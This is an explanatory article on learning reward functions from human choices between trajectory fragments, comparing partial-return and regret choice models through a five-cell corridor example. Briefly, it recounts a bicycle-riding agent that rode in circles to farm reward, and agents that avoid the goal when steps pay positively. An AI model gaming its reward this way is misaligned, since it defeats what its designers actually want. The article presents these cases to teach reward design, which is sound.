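# Learning reward functions from human choices between partial trajectories: why the choice model matters

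## Learning what someone wants from their choices

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out its goal from human judgements, so no engineer has to write the goal as a formula. In a common version, a person watches two short fragments of behaviour, such as two clips of a simulated robot, and picks the one they prefer. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, a program fits a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. Developers have used this procedure on video games, simulated robots and, with text in place of clips, large language models.

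To infer a reward function from someone's choices, a program needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's goals produce their choices. The rule is needed because the same choice can have different reasons. Someone who picks the left-hand clip may have liked what happened in it, judged that the robot was acting sensibly, or expected things to go well after the clip stopped. Two programs with different choice models can therefore infer different reward functions from the same choices, and agents trained on those reward functions can behave differently.

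### Why designers learn rewards, and why from fragments

Some goals are easy to write as a reward function. In chess, a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position captures everything that matters to a player who cares only about winning (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). Such a player guards the queen only because doing so helps to win, so the queen needs no reward of its own. Most practical goals are harder to write this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised learning from choices between clips, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express a well-scrambled egg in those terms.

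An engineer can try a simpler formula that roughly matches the goal, but the agent will optimise the formula as written. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it rode towards the goal.

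If a person can perform a task, a program can infer the reward from demonstrations. People cannot easily demonstrate how to control a body with many joints and an inhuman shape, but they can often recognise good movement. Nobody had a reward formula for a backflip, but Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips from 900 human choices, which took less than an hour to collect.

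A person cannot score every moment of training, because the agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward function to them, and use that function to train the agent. They ask for comparisons because, in their work with raters, people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They also tested a program in place of the human, fitting reward functions either to its comparisons or to the exact total reward in each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot and made exact totals hard to fit. On the Atari video games, neither method was consistently better. Because no human gave the scores, this test does not show how well people rate clips.

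The person ultimately cares about the whole course of behaviour, but Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that an infinite course contains more than anyone can take in. A single frame gives too little context. Christiano and colleagues settled on clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average question. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Raters needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips. Past a certain length, their response time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and the team aimed for the shortest clips in that range. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked about whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human effort.

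Short clips usually end before the consequences of the behavior they show. For example, a clip may end after a robot has begun to topple but before it falls. Choice models differ over whether, and how, the coming fall affects the person's choice.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has states (the situations the agent can be in) and actions (what it can do there). Transition probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They depend only on the current state and action, so a state must contain everything about the past that still matters. A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives a number for how much the person values taking action $a$ in state $s$ for its own sake. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

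The running example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The cells are the states. The agent can move left or right, and every move succeeds, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves the agent in place. Cell 4 is the goal, and the task ends when the agent gets there. The reward is $r = -1$ for both actions in cells 0 to 3, because the person only wants the agent to reach the goal quickly.

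The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. An agent that walks straight from cell 0 to the goal takes four steps and gets a return of −4. In a task that never ends, this sum can be infinite, so designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same walk would have a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about −3.44. The corridor example doesn't use discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

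The value of a state is the return to expect from that state onward under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The action value is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

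The advantage, $A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better or worse action $a$ is in state $s$ than following the policy $\pi$.

Value depends on the policy as well as the state. An agent that flips a fair coin at every step needs 20 steps on average to get from cell 0 to the goal, so cell 0 is worth −20 under that policy and −4 under the policy of always moving right. Value also depends on the transition probabilities, so a person who misunderstands how the corridor works will expect a different future when starting from the same cell.

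An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Researchers mark its functions with a star, as in $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$. The optimal advantage $A^*$ is zero for a best action and negative for any other. For example, moving left from cell 2 takes one step and puts the agent in cell 1, three steps from the goal, so the action value is −1 − 3 = −4. Cell 2 has a value of −2, so the advantage is −2, because the agent wastes one step and needs another to undo it. Moving left from cell 0 wastes only one step, so its advantage is −1.

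| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value $V^*$ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Action value of moving right | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | task over |
| Action value of moving left | −5 | −5 | −4 | −3 | task over |
| Advantage of moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | task over |
| Advantage of moving left | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | task over |

### From choices to a reward function

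The learning procedure starts from a set of partial trajectories. A partial trajectory (also called a fragment or segment) is a finite sequence of states and actions, $\sigma = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$. It contains no rewards, so the person sees only the behaviour.

The program shows a person two fragments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and records the answer as a pair of numbers $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$. Choosing $\sigma_1$ is recorded as (1, 0), choosing $\sigma_2$ as (0, 1), and "equally good" as (0.5, 0.5). Christiano and colleagues also let people say they could not compare two fragments, and left those pairs out of the data.

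Next, for any candidate reward function $\hat r$, the program has to calculate how probable each answer would be if $\hat r$ were what the person wanted. It uses $\hat r$ to give each fragment a score, here written $g_{\hat r}(\sigma)$, and passes the difference between the two scores through the logistic function:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[g_{\hat r}(\sigma_1) - g_{\hat r}(\sigma_2)\right]\right)}$$

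The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to". When two fragments have equal scores, people choose each with probability 0.5. The probability of choosing the higher-scoring fragment rises to 0.73 with a lead of 1, 0.88 with a lead of 2 and 0.98 with a lead of 4. People who follow this rule choose almost at random between fragments with similar scores and seldom pick the worse one when the scores are far apart. This rule is the logit model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Psychologists and economists know its general form as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and machine learning researchers often describe it as a Boltzmann distribution. Elo chess ratings use the same idea to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

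The last step is to find the reward function under which the recorded answers are most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and in practice it means minimising the cross-entropy loss over the whole dataset $D$:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu) \in D} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

Suppose the current $\hat r$ gives $\sigma_1$ a probability of 0.88. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the person chose $\sigma_1$ and 2.13 if they chose $\sigma_2$. The program adjusts $\hat r$ to reduce the total loss. For the corridor, $\hat r$ could be a table of eight numbers, one for each of the two actions in each of cells 0 to 3. For a robot or a video game, it is a neural network whose weights the program adjusts.

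When people disagree with themselves or with one another, the frequency of each choice helps determine how far apart the scores should be. If raters see the same pair 100 times and choose $\sigma_1$ in 88 cases, the loss for that pair is lowest when $\sigma_1$ scores higher by ln(88/12), or about 2. If they choose $\sigma_1$ all 100 times, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Christiano and colleagues kept the scores within bounds by penalizing large network weights. They also departed from the pure logit model by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate however obvious the right answer is. This limits the loss from a single wrong answer to about 3.0.

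Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, stress that the loss is under-specified without a formula for the probability of a choice. With the logistic function in place, this requires a formula for the score. The score could be the sum of the rewards inside the fragment, the sum of the advantages of its actions, or the sum of the rewards plus the value of the last state. All three fit into the same equations. A poor choice of score causes no visible failure, because the program still returns whichever $\hat r$ fits the answers best under that score.

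### When two reward functions count as the same

An agent can act as a person wants without learning their exact reward values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise in terms of what the reward function is used for. Ambiguity between several candidates is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the application. For example, a designer who wants the best behaviour can treat two reward functions as the same if they have the same optimal policies.

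Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number passes this test in every task. For example, the best route through a corridor is the same whether the penalty is 1 or 10 per step. The multiplication does change the predicted choices, because larger rewards widen the gaps between scores, which makes the model predict more consistent choices. Many versions of the logit model include a separate "temperature" to measure how noisy people's choices are, but Knox and colleagues leave it out because the scale of the learned rewards already captures this.

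Adding the same constant to every reward preserves the ranking of policies only in some tasks. It does so if every run from a given state lasts equally long, or if no run ever ends, because the constant then raises every policy's expected return by the same amount. In the corridor, the length of a run depends on what the agent does. If 0.5 is added to each reward, the agent still receives -0.5 per step and heads for the goal. If 1 is added, each step has a reward of 0 and all policies are equally good. If 2 is added, the agent receives 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues describe the same reversal in a larger grid. Christiano and colleagues did not face this problem because they had removed all variable-length episodes from their tasks. They did this because the end of an episode, for instance when a robot falls over, would have given the agent information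 about the task that did not come from a human.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in the paper that Klassen's slides present. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with $\Phi = 0$ at states where the task ends. Then add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

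The set of optimal policies does not change. Without discounting, each move adds the potential of the new state to the reward and subtracts that of the old one, so over a whole run all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which the agent's later choices cannot affect. The proof for the general case subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines $Q^*$, which gives the same equation for the new rewards. Values and action values therefore both fall by $\Phi(s)$, and advantages do not change. The condition on final states is needed because the agent never leaves them, so a potential at the goal would be a reward or penalty for finishing that no later move cancels.

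Potential-based shaping would have stopped the bicycle agent from riding in circles. If the potential rises towards the goal, the agent loses as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back, so a full circle earns nothing. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another explanation of why the added rewards are harmless. An agent that receives them learns in the same way as an agent that doesn't receive them but starts with different estimates of its action values.

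With discounting, adding a constant $c$ to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, which is allowed as long as no state ends the task. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, positive scaling and shaping are the only changes to the reward that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

Shaping can make a reward function look very different. If the potential is the corridor's optimal values, a move to the right earns −1 + 1 = 0, a move to the left from cells 1 to 3 earns −1 − 1 = −2, and a move to the left from cell 0 earns −1. These are the advantages from the table. Someone who read these numbers as a description of what the person wants would conclude that the person dislikes moving left, when they only mind the time it takes. Either reward function would still lead an agent to behave optimally in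 this corridor.

Over a fragment, however, shaping does not fully cancel. Without discounting, it changes the fragment's total reward by the potential of its last state minus that of its first, and this amount can differ between the two fragments being compared. So two reward functions can agree on the best behaviour but, depending on how fragments are scored, give different probabilities for a person's choice.

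### Two pairs from the corridor

Imagine that you want the agent to reach cell 4 in as few steps as possible, and you know how the corridor works. Somebody shows you two pairs of two-step fragments.

In the first pair, both fragments start in cell 2. One agent moves right twice and reaches the goal (2-3-4). The other moves left twice and ends at the far end of the corridor (2-1-0).

In pair two, one agent starts in cell 0 and moves right twice, ending in the middle (0-1-2). The other starts in cell 3, moves left and then right, and ends where it began, one step from the goal (3-2-3).

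Which fragment would you choose in each pair, and what about it decided you?

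## The view that people add up the rewards they see

The partial return model is the simplest way to score a fragment. It adds up the rewards of the steps the person sees and ignores everything before and after them:

$$g_{\hat r}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

Christiano and colleagues put this score into the logit model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the two sums. They did not discount rewards, so a reward counts equally at the start and end of a clip, but they thought a discounted sum would also be reasonable.

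In the two pairs from the corridor, every fragment has two steps with a reward of −1 each. All four fragments therefore total −2, and the model predicts a 50 per cent chance for each choice, even though 2-3-4 reaches the goal, 2-1-0 ends as far from it as possible, and 3-2-3 ends where it started. If you had a clear favourite in either pair, this model cannot explain it with the rewards you were asked to imagine. The same thing happens in other tasks where the reward stays constant until the end, which Knox and colleagues say include chess, go and football. A stretch of chess that stops before the final move totals 0, whether the player is about to win or to lose.

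### From whole trajectories to clips

The model came from earlier work in which an expert compared whole trajectories. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to train swarms of robots this way. Their program sorted a robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each trajectory by the fraction of time it spent in each cluster, and scored it by a weighted sum of those fractions. If we treat each weight as the reward for one step in its cluster, the score is the average reward per step, which ranks trajectories of equal length the same way as total reward.

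The expert in this scheme only has to judge whether each new trajectory beats the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues tested the scheme on two simulated problems, getting a car up a mountain and choosing doses of a cancer drug. After about 15 comparisons, it matched a method that started from an expert's demonstration. A program played the expert in both tests, so they are not evidence of how people judge. In the drug problem, the program preferred whichever treatment left the lowest total of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. The learned score was a sum over the whole treatment, while the program judged how the treatment ended. The sum still worked, presumably because treatments that keep patients in healthy states for longer also tend to leave them in one. Akrour and colleagues suspected that a real expert might like or dislike a trajectory because of some fragments of it, but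 left this for future work.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons to learn how people want a car to drive. Its program generates pairs of trajectories, chosen so that the person's answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. A follow-up, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), generates the questions in batches so that the person spends less time waiting. It scores a trajectory $\xi$ as $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the trajectory and $w$ gives the weight the person puts on each. The scores then go into the logit model. The features describe the trajectory as a whole, so the score is a sum over steps only when every feature is itself a sum over steps. Both trajectories in a question start from the same state, and the other cars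 behave identically in both, so neither trajectory starts with an advantage.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues replaced whole trajectories with clips, which generally began in different states. They used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a robot hop forward or keeping a pendulum upright, and seven Atari games. Each task already had a reward formula, which the team hid from the agents and used to measure their performance. This let the team compare them with agents trained directly on the formula. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds in the games (25 steps).

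Human raters made 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. They had instructions to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw in the clip. They also had a short guide to each task. For the hopping robot, they were to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and then at how high it was. In other runs, a program took the rater's place and always picked the clip with the higher total of true reward.

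With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. Human answers were usually slightly less effective than the program's, and at worst half as efficient. The Atari results were mixed. With the program's answers, agents matched or came close to the performance of ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, approached that performance more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers were often about as useful as 40 per cent fewer answers from the program, and on Qbert the agent trained on them did not get past the first level. But on Enduro, a racing game, the raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and their agent did better than one trained on the true reward by the same method. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because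 the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The team also trained behaviours that had no reward formula. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach a running robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to stay level with the other cars. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about \$25 for the computing in an Atari run.

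These experiments showed that a reward function fitted with the sum can train capable agents, but they are much weaker evidence that people add up rewards. The program that stood in for the rater was built to follow the partial return model without noise, so its results only show what happens when the model is true. The tests with human raters could have exposed a wrong choice model, but each was a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the robotics tasks. When human answers did worse on Atari, the team suggested labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as causes. A poor choice model could have had the same effect, and none of the variants they tested replaced the sum with another score. The robotics tasks also suited the model, because their rewards depended on distances, positions and speeds, which a rater can see in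 almost any clip.

### The case for the sum

The main practical advantage is that a program can calculate the sum without knowing anything about the future. In the first corridor pair, the difference between the two scores is

$$\hat r(2, \text{right}) + \hat r(3, \text{right}) - \hat r(2, \text{left}) - \hat r(1, \text{left})$$

The program looks up four numbers in its table. It does not need information about where the moves lead or how far away the goal is. When the reward function is a table or a weighted sum of features, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression, in which any locally best solution is also the best overall. With a neural network, the program runs each step through the network and adds up the outputs.

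A score that includes values requires much more computation. To calculate it exactly, the program has to work out how well an agent could do from each state under the current $\hat r$, and repeat this whenever $\hat r$ changes. That is easy in a corridor with five cells, but in an Atari game it would mean training a new agent at every update. Anyone who wants to use values in tasks of that size has to approximate them.

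Raters also need to know less to judge a partial trajectory by the sum of its rewards. Someone can notice that a robot bumped into a wall without knowing what the best manoeuvre would have been. Knox and colleagues, who argue for a different score, accept that they are assuming people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this is less true where people lack expertise.

When people compare whole courses of behaviour, the sum is exact, because the total reward over the whole course is by definition what the person wants to be high. Knox and colleagues provide a formula that shows what goes missing in shorter fragments. If every action has a certain outcome, a fragment falls short of the best possible result by

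$$V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

For 2-1-0 in the corridor, this is −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4, which is the number of steps the agent has wasted. The formula includes the values of the first and last states, which the partial return leaves out. If two fragments start in the same state, the first value is the same for both and cancels out. If both end in a state where the task is over, the last value is zero. When both conditions hold, only the sums of rewards can differ, so it makes no difference whether this score or the partial return is used.

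### The sum in current research

In 2022 Knox and colleagues wrote that nearly all recent work on learning rewards from choices between fragments assumed the partial return model. Robotics researchers still use it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road robot using 350 human comparisons. They use the logit model and score each clip by the discounted sum of its predicted rewards. They introduce the sum as a way to combine the single-step predictions and give no argument for it there. Both clips in a pair have the same start, goal and obstacles, which avoids one of the two problems with short fragments. Their new idea is that raters also tick reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the share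 of successful runs from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent.

Theorists often avoid both problems by comparing whole episodes. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an ideal judge who compares the agent's episode with one from a fixed reference policy. Both episodes start in the same state, and the probability of each answer depends on the difference between their rewards. The reward can be any function of the whole episode and need not be a sum over steps. Shi and colleagues describe their reward model as a convenient way to represent the judge's comparisons, and state their guarantees in terms of the probabilities of the answers.

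Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, keep the logit model but apply it to log-probabilities instead of rewards. They propose correcting a program's predictions of how the world works by asking people which of two imagined fragments is more physically realistic. Each fragment's score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the program gives to its transitions. Adding is exactly right here, because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. Their paper is only indirect evidence for the partial return model, since they describe fitting rewards to choices between fragments as the usual method but use a different one themselves.

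### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of adding up rewards with two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe but drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the total reward is 0. In the other, the car starts out on course for a crash but escapes with only a scrape, which gives a negative reward.

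The partial return model predicts that people will usually choose the first clip. It puts the probability at 88 per cent if the scrape has a reward of −2, and 98 per cent if the reward is −4. The prediction is the same however severe the coming crash is, because the crash is outside the clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose the escape. The example is a thought experiment, and someone who followed the 2017 instructions exactly might well choose the car that has not hit anything.

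A defender of the sum can reply that the clip is too short. If it ran for another second, the total would include the crash and the prediction would reverse. Lengthening the fragments also works for the first corridor pair. Suppose both fragments run for two more steps, with the second agent now moving right. The first agent has already reached the goal and stays at −2, while the second is back in cell 2 with −4, so the model predicts that 88 per cent of choices will favour the first. If the second agent carries on to the goal, its total falls to −6 and the prediction rises to 98 per cent.

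Christiano and colleagues saw some of this benefit when they compared clips instead of single frames. In Atari games where points are rare, two clips quite often both had a reward of zero, so the program simulating the rater called a tie. The team reported that, because they used clips, ties never made up a large majority of the data. In the robotics tasks, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames.

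Longer fragments take longer to judge, however, and they help only if the consequences arrive before the fragment ends. A mistake on move ten of a chess game may not affect the total until the game is lost, forty moves later. Extra length also doesn't correct for different starting points. If both fragments in the second corridor pair run until the agent reaches the goal, 0-1-2-3-4 totals −4 and 3-2-3-4 totals −3. The model now predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose the agent that wasted two steps, because it started closer to the goal. No single fragment length works for every task. For any fixed length, Knox and colleagues show how to construct a task with two reward functions that call for different actions but produce the same choices from someone who always picks the higher total.

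## The view that people judge the quality of the decisions

Knox and colleagues propose that people choose between fragments by how well the agent acted given where it started. For example, a driver who swerves away from a wall and only scrapes it may have done as well as anyone could from that position. Their measure is regret, the amount by which a fragment falls short of the best possible decisions. In their model, the lower a fragment's regret, the more likely people are to choose it.

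### Regret when every action has a certain outcome

Take a single step. Before it, the best return the agent can still get is $V^*(s_t)$. After it, the agent has collected the reward for the step, and the best it can get from there is $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The regret of the step is what the agent has lost in between:

$$\text{regret}_d(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = V^*(s_t) - \left[r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})\right]$$

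The subscript $d$ stands for deterministic, because the formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. The regret of a fragment is the sum over its steps. For two steps, this is

$$\left[V^*(s_0) - r(s_0, a_0) - V^*(s_1)\right] + \left[V^*(s_1) - r(s_1, a_1) - V^*(s_2)\right]$$

The value of the middle state appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer fragment all the intermediate values cancel in the same way, which leaves the shortfall formula given earlier:

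$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_T)$$

The partial return is the middle term. The value of the first state corrects for a good or bad starting position, and the value of the last state accounts for what happens after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues predict choices by using the negated regret as the score in the logit model.

Suppose the crash has a reward of −50 and the scrape −2. The first car starts in a safe state with a value of 0, collects no reward and ends in a state with a value of −50, so its regret is 50. The second car could do no better than a scrape from where it started, so its first state has a value of −2. It collects −2 and ends in safety, so its regret is 0. Under this model, the gap of 50 makes people almost certain to choose the second car, whereas the partial return model gave the first car an 88 per cent chance of being chosen.

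The regret model also distinguishes between the fragments in each corridor pair. In the first pair, 2-3-4 has a regret of 0 and 2-1-0 has a regret of 4, so the model predicts that people choose 2-3-4 with a probability of 0.98. In the second pair, 0-1-2 has a regret of 0, while 3-2-3 wastes two steps and has a regret of −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. The predicted probability of choosing 0-1-2 is therefore 0.88. If both agents in the second pair continue to the goal, the prediction stays at 0.88, because the extra moves are optimal and add no regret. The partial return model favoured the wasteful agent for these longer fragments.

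However, the regret model assigns equal probability to any two flawless fragments. It gives 2-3-4 and 0-1-2 a probability of 0.5 each, although only the first reaches the goal. If you prefer the fragment that reaches the goal, the model does not describe your choice.

### Regret when luck plays a part

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000 with a chance of one in a thousand. Buying it has an expected return of −2 + 1 = −1, and not buying it has a return of 0, so the best decision is not to buy, and the value of the starting state is 0. By the formula above, buying a losing ticket has a regret of 2, and buying a winning ticket has a regret of −998. The lucky buyer appears to have done better than the best possible decision, so the model predicts that people will almost always choose the fragment with the winning ticket over one in which nobody buys a ticket. The partial return model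 makes the same prediction.

Knox and colleagues remove the luck from the formula. The luck in a step is the difference between how things turned out and what the action was worth on average:

$$\left[r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})\right] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

For the winning ticket this is 998 − (−1) = 999, and for the losing one it is −2 − (−1) = −1. When they add this term to the regret of the step, the reward and the value of the next state cancel, leaving $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$. That is the negated optimal advantage, so the regret of a whole fragment is

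$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Both ticket buyers now have a regret of 1, whatever the result of the draw, and the model predicts that 73 per cent of choices will go to the person who kept their money. The two formulas agree when outcomes are certain, because there is no luck to remove. The corridor's regrets are therefore the sums of the advantages in the earlier table. For example, 2-1-0 contains two moves with an advantage of −2 each.

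In this general form, a fragment has a regret of 0 if it contains only optimal actions and a positive regret otherwise. The deterministic form loses this property when chance is involved. Knox and colleagues use the property to prove that an unlimited number of choices is enough to identify the optimal policies.

People may not ignore luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that their training and how the question is asked can influence which they judge. They suggest using the deterministic form for people who judge outcomes, even in tasks that involve chance. They also collected choices from people who compared routes in a delivery game, but nothing in that game depends on chance. The two forms are identical there, so the data cannot show which one people follow.

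### Estimating regret while the reward is unknown

To calculate regret exactly, a program would have to solve the whole task again every time it adjusts its candidate $\hat r$, because changing the reward for one action in cell 3 can change the optimal value of every cell in the corridor.

Knox and colleagues avoid this by doing most of the work in advance. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\hat r = w^\top \phi$. For a given policy, they calculate how much of each feature the agent can expect to accumulate from each state onward. These totals, called successor features and written $\psi^\pi(s)$, do not depend on the weights. The value of the policy under any candidate reward is then a simple product:

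$$V^\pi_{\hat r}(s) = w^\top \psi^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the corridor's features count left moves and right moves. An agent that always moves right from cell 2 makes no left moves and two right moves. If every move has a reward of −1, its value is −2. If a right move has a reward of −3 instead, its value is −6, and the program can compute this without simulating the walk again.

The program prepares successor features for a collection of policies. For each candidate reward function, it estimates the optimal value of a state as the highest value that any policy in the collection achieves there:

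$$V^*_{\hat r}(s) \approx \max_{\pi} \; w^\top \psi^\pi(s)$$

It estimates $Q^*$ in the same way. In practice, Knox and colleagues replace the maximum with an average dominated by the best policies, so that they can adjust the weights by gradient descent. No policy can do better than the optimal one, so the estimated value is never too high, but it is too low if the collection lacks a good policy. With only the always-right policy and a reward of +1 per move, the estimate for cell 2 would be 2, while the true optimum is unbounded because an agent could keep collecting rewards by never reaching the goal.

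To build the collection, they generated random reward functions, found the best policy for each and kept the new ones, stopping after 300 repeats in a row. They left out any policy that was also optimal under the true reward, because someone with a real task would be unlikely to have one already. This gave them 70 reward functions for the delivery task in their human study.

They first tested both choice models on 100 randomly generated grid tasks, using choices simulated from the same model that was used for learning. With 30 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 tasks and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 choices, the counts were 96 and 91. The approximation therefore works on small grids when the choices follow regret. However, it was slower than adding up rewards, and its loss repeatedly fell and then spiked during training, so they kept the reward function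 with the lowest loss.

The delivery task had only six reward features. For rewards that are not a weighted sum of known features, Knox and colleagues suggest training a neural network under the partial return model and using its last internal layer as the features. They are optimistic about scaling up the method because inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, also began by needing to solve a task over and over, and researchers have since made a lot of progress on it.

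### Learning the policy directly

*Contrastive Preference Learning*, by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues including Knox (2023), removes the reward function. Under the regret model, a choice depends on advantages, and these already show which actions are best. A program could try to learn a table of advantages, but most tables of numbers are not the optimal advantages of any reward function. In the corridor, for instance, the two moves from a cell can't both have a negative advantage, because one of them must be the best and so have an advantage of zero.

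Hejna and colleagues get around this with entropy-regularised control, in which the agent still maximises an expected discounted sum, but each step now counts as

$$r(s, a) + \alpha \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, since it is larger for less probable actions, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The optimal policy now gives every action a positive probability, and a higher one to actions with higher action values.

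In each state, the agent has to choose probabilities that maximise the average of $Q^*(s, a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $Q^*$ includes future bonuses. The solution makes each probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s, a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q^*(s, a')/\alpha)}$$

Putting these probabilities back into the average gives the value of the state, $V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q^*(s, a')/\alpha)$. The denominator above is therefore $\exp(V^*(s)/\alpha)$, and dividing by it gives $\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp(A^*(s, a)/\alpha)$. Taking logarithms,

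$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The program can now replace every advantage in a fragment's score with a log-probability. If $\sigma^+$ is the fragment the person chose and $\sigma^-$ the one they rejected, the loss for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\sum_{(\sigma^+, \sigma^-) \in D} \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[g_\pi(\sigma^+) - g_\pi(\sigma^-)\right]\right)}, \qquad g_\pi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

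This is the usual cross-entropy loss with a policy in place of the reward function. Minimising it makes the actions in chosen fragments more probable relative to those in rejected ones. Training doesn't require calculated values or a model of the environment, because a rater who follows the regret model has already taken the consequences of each action into account.

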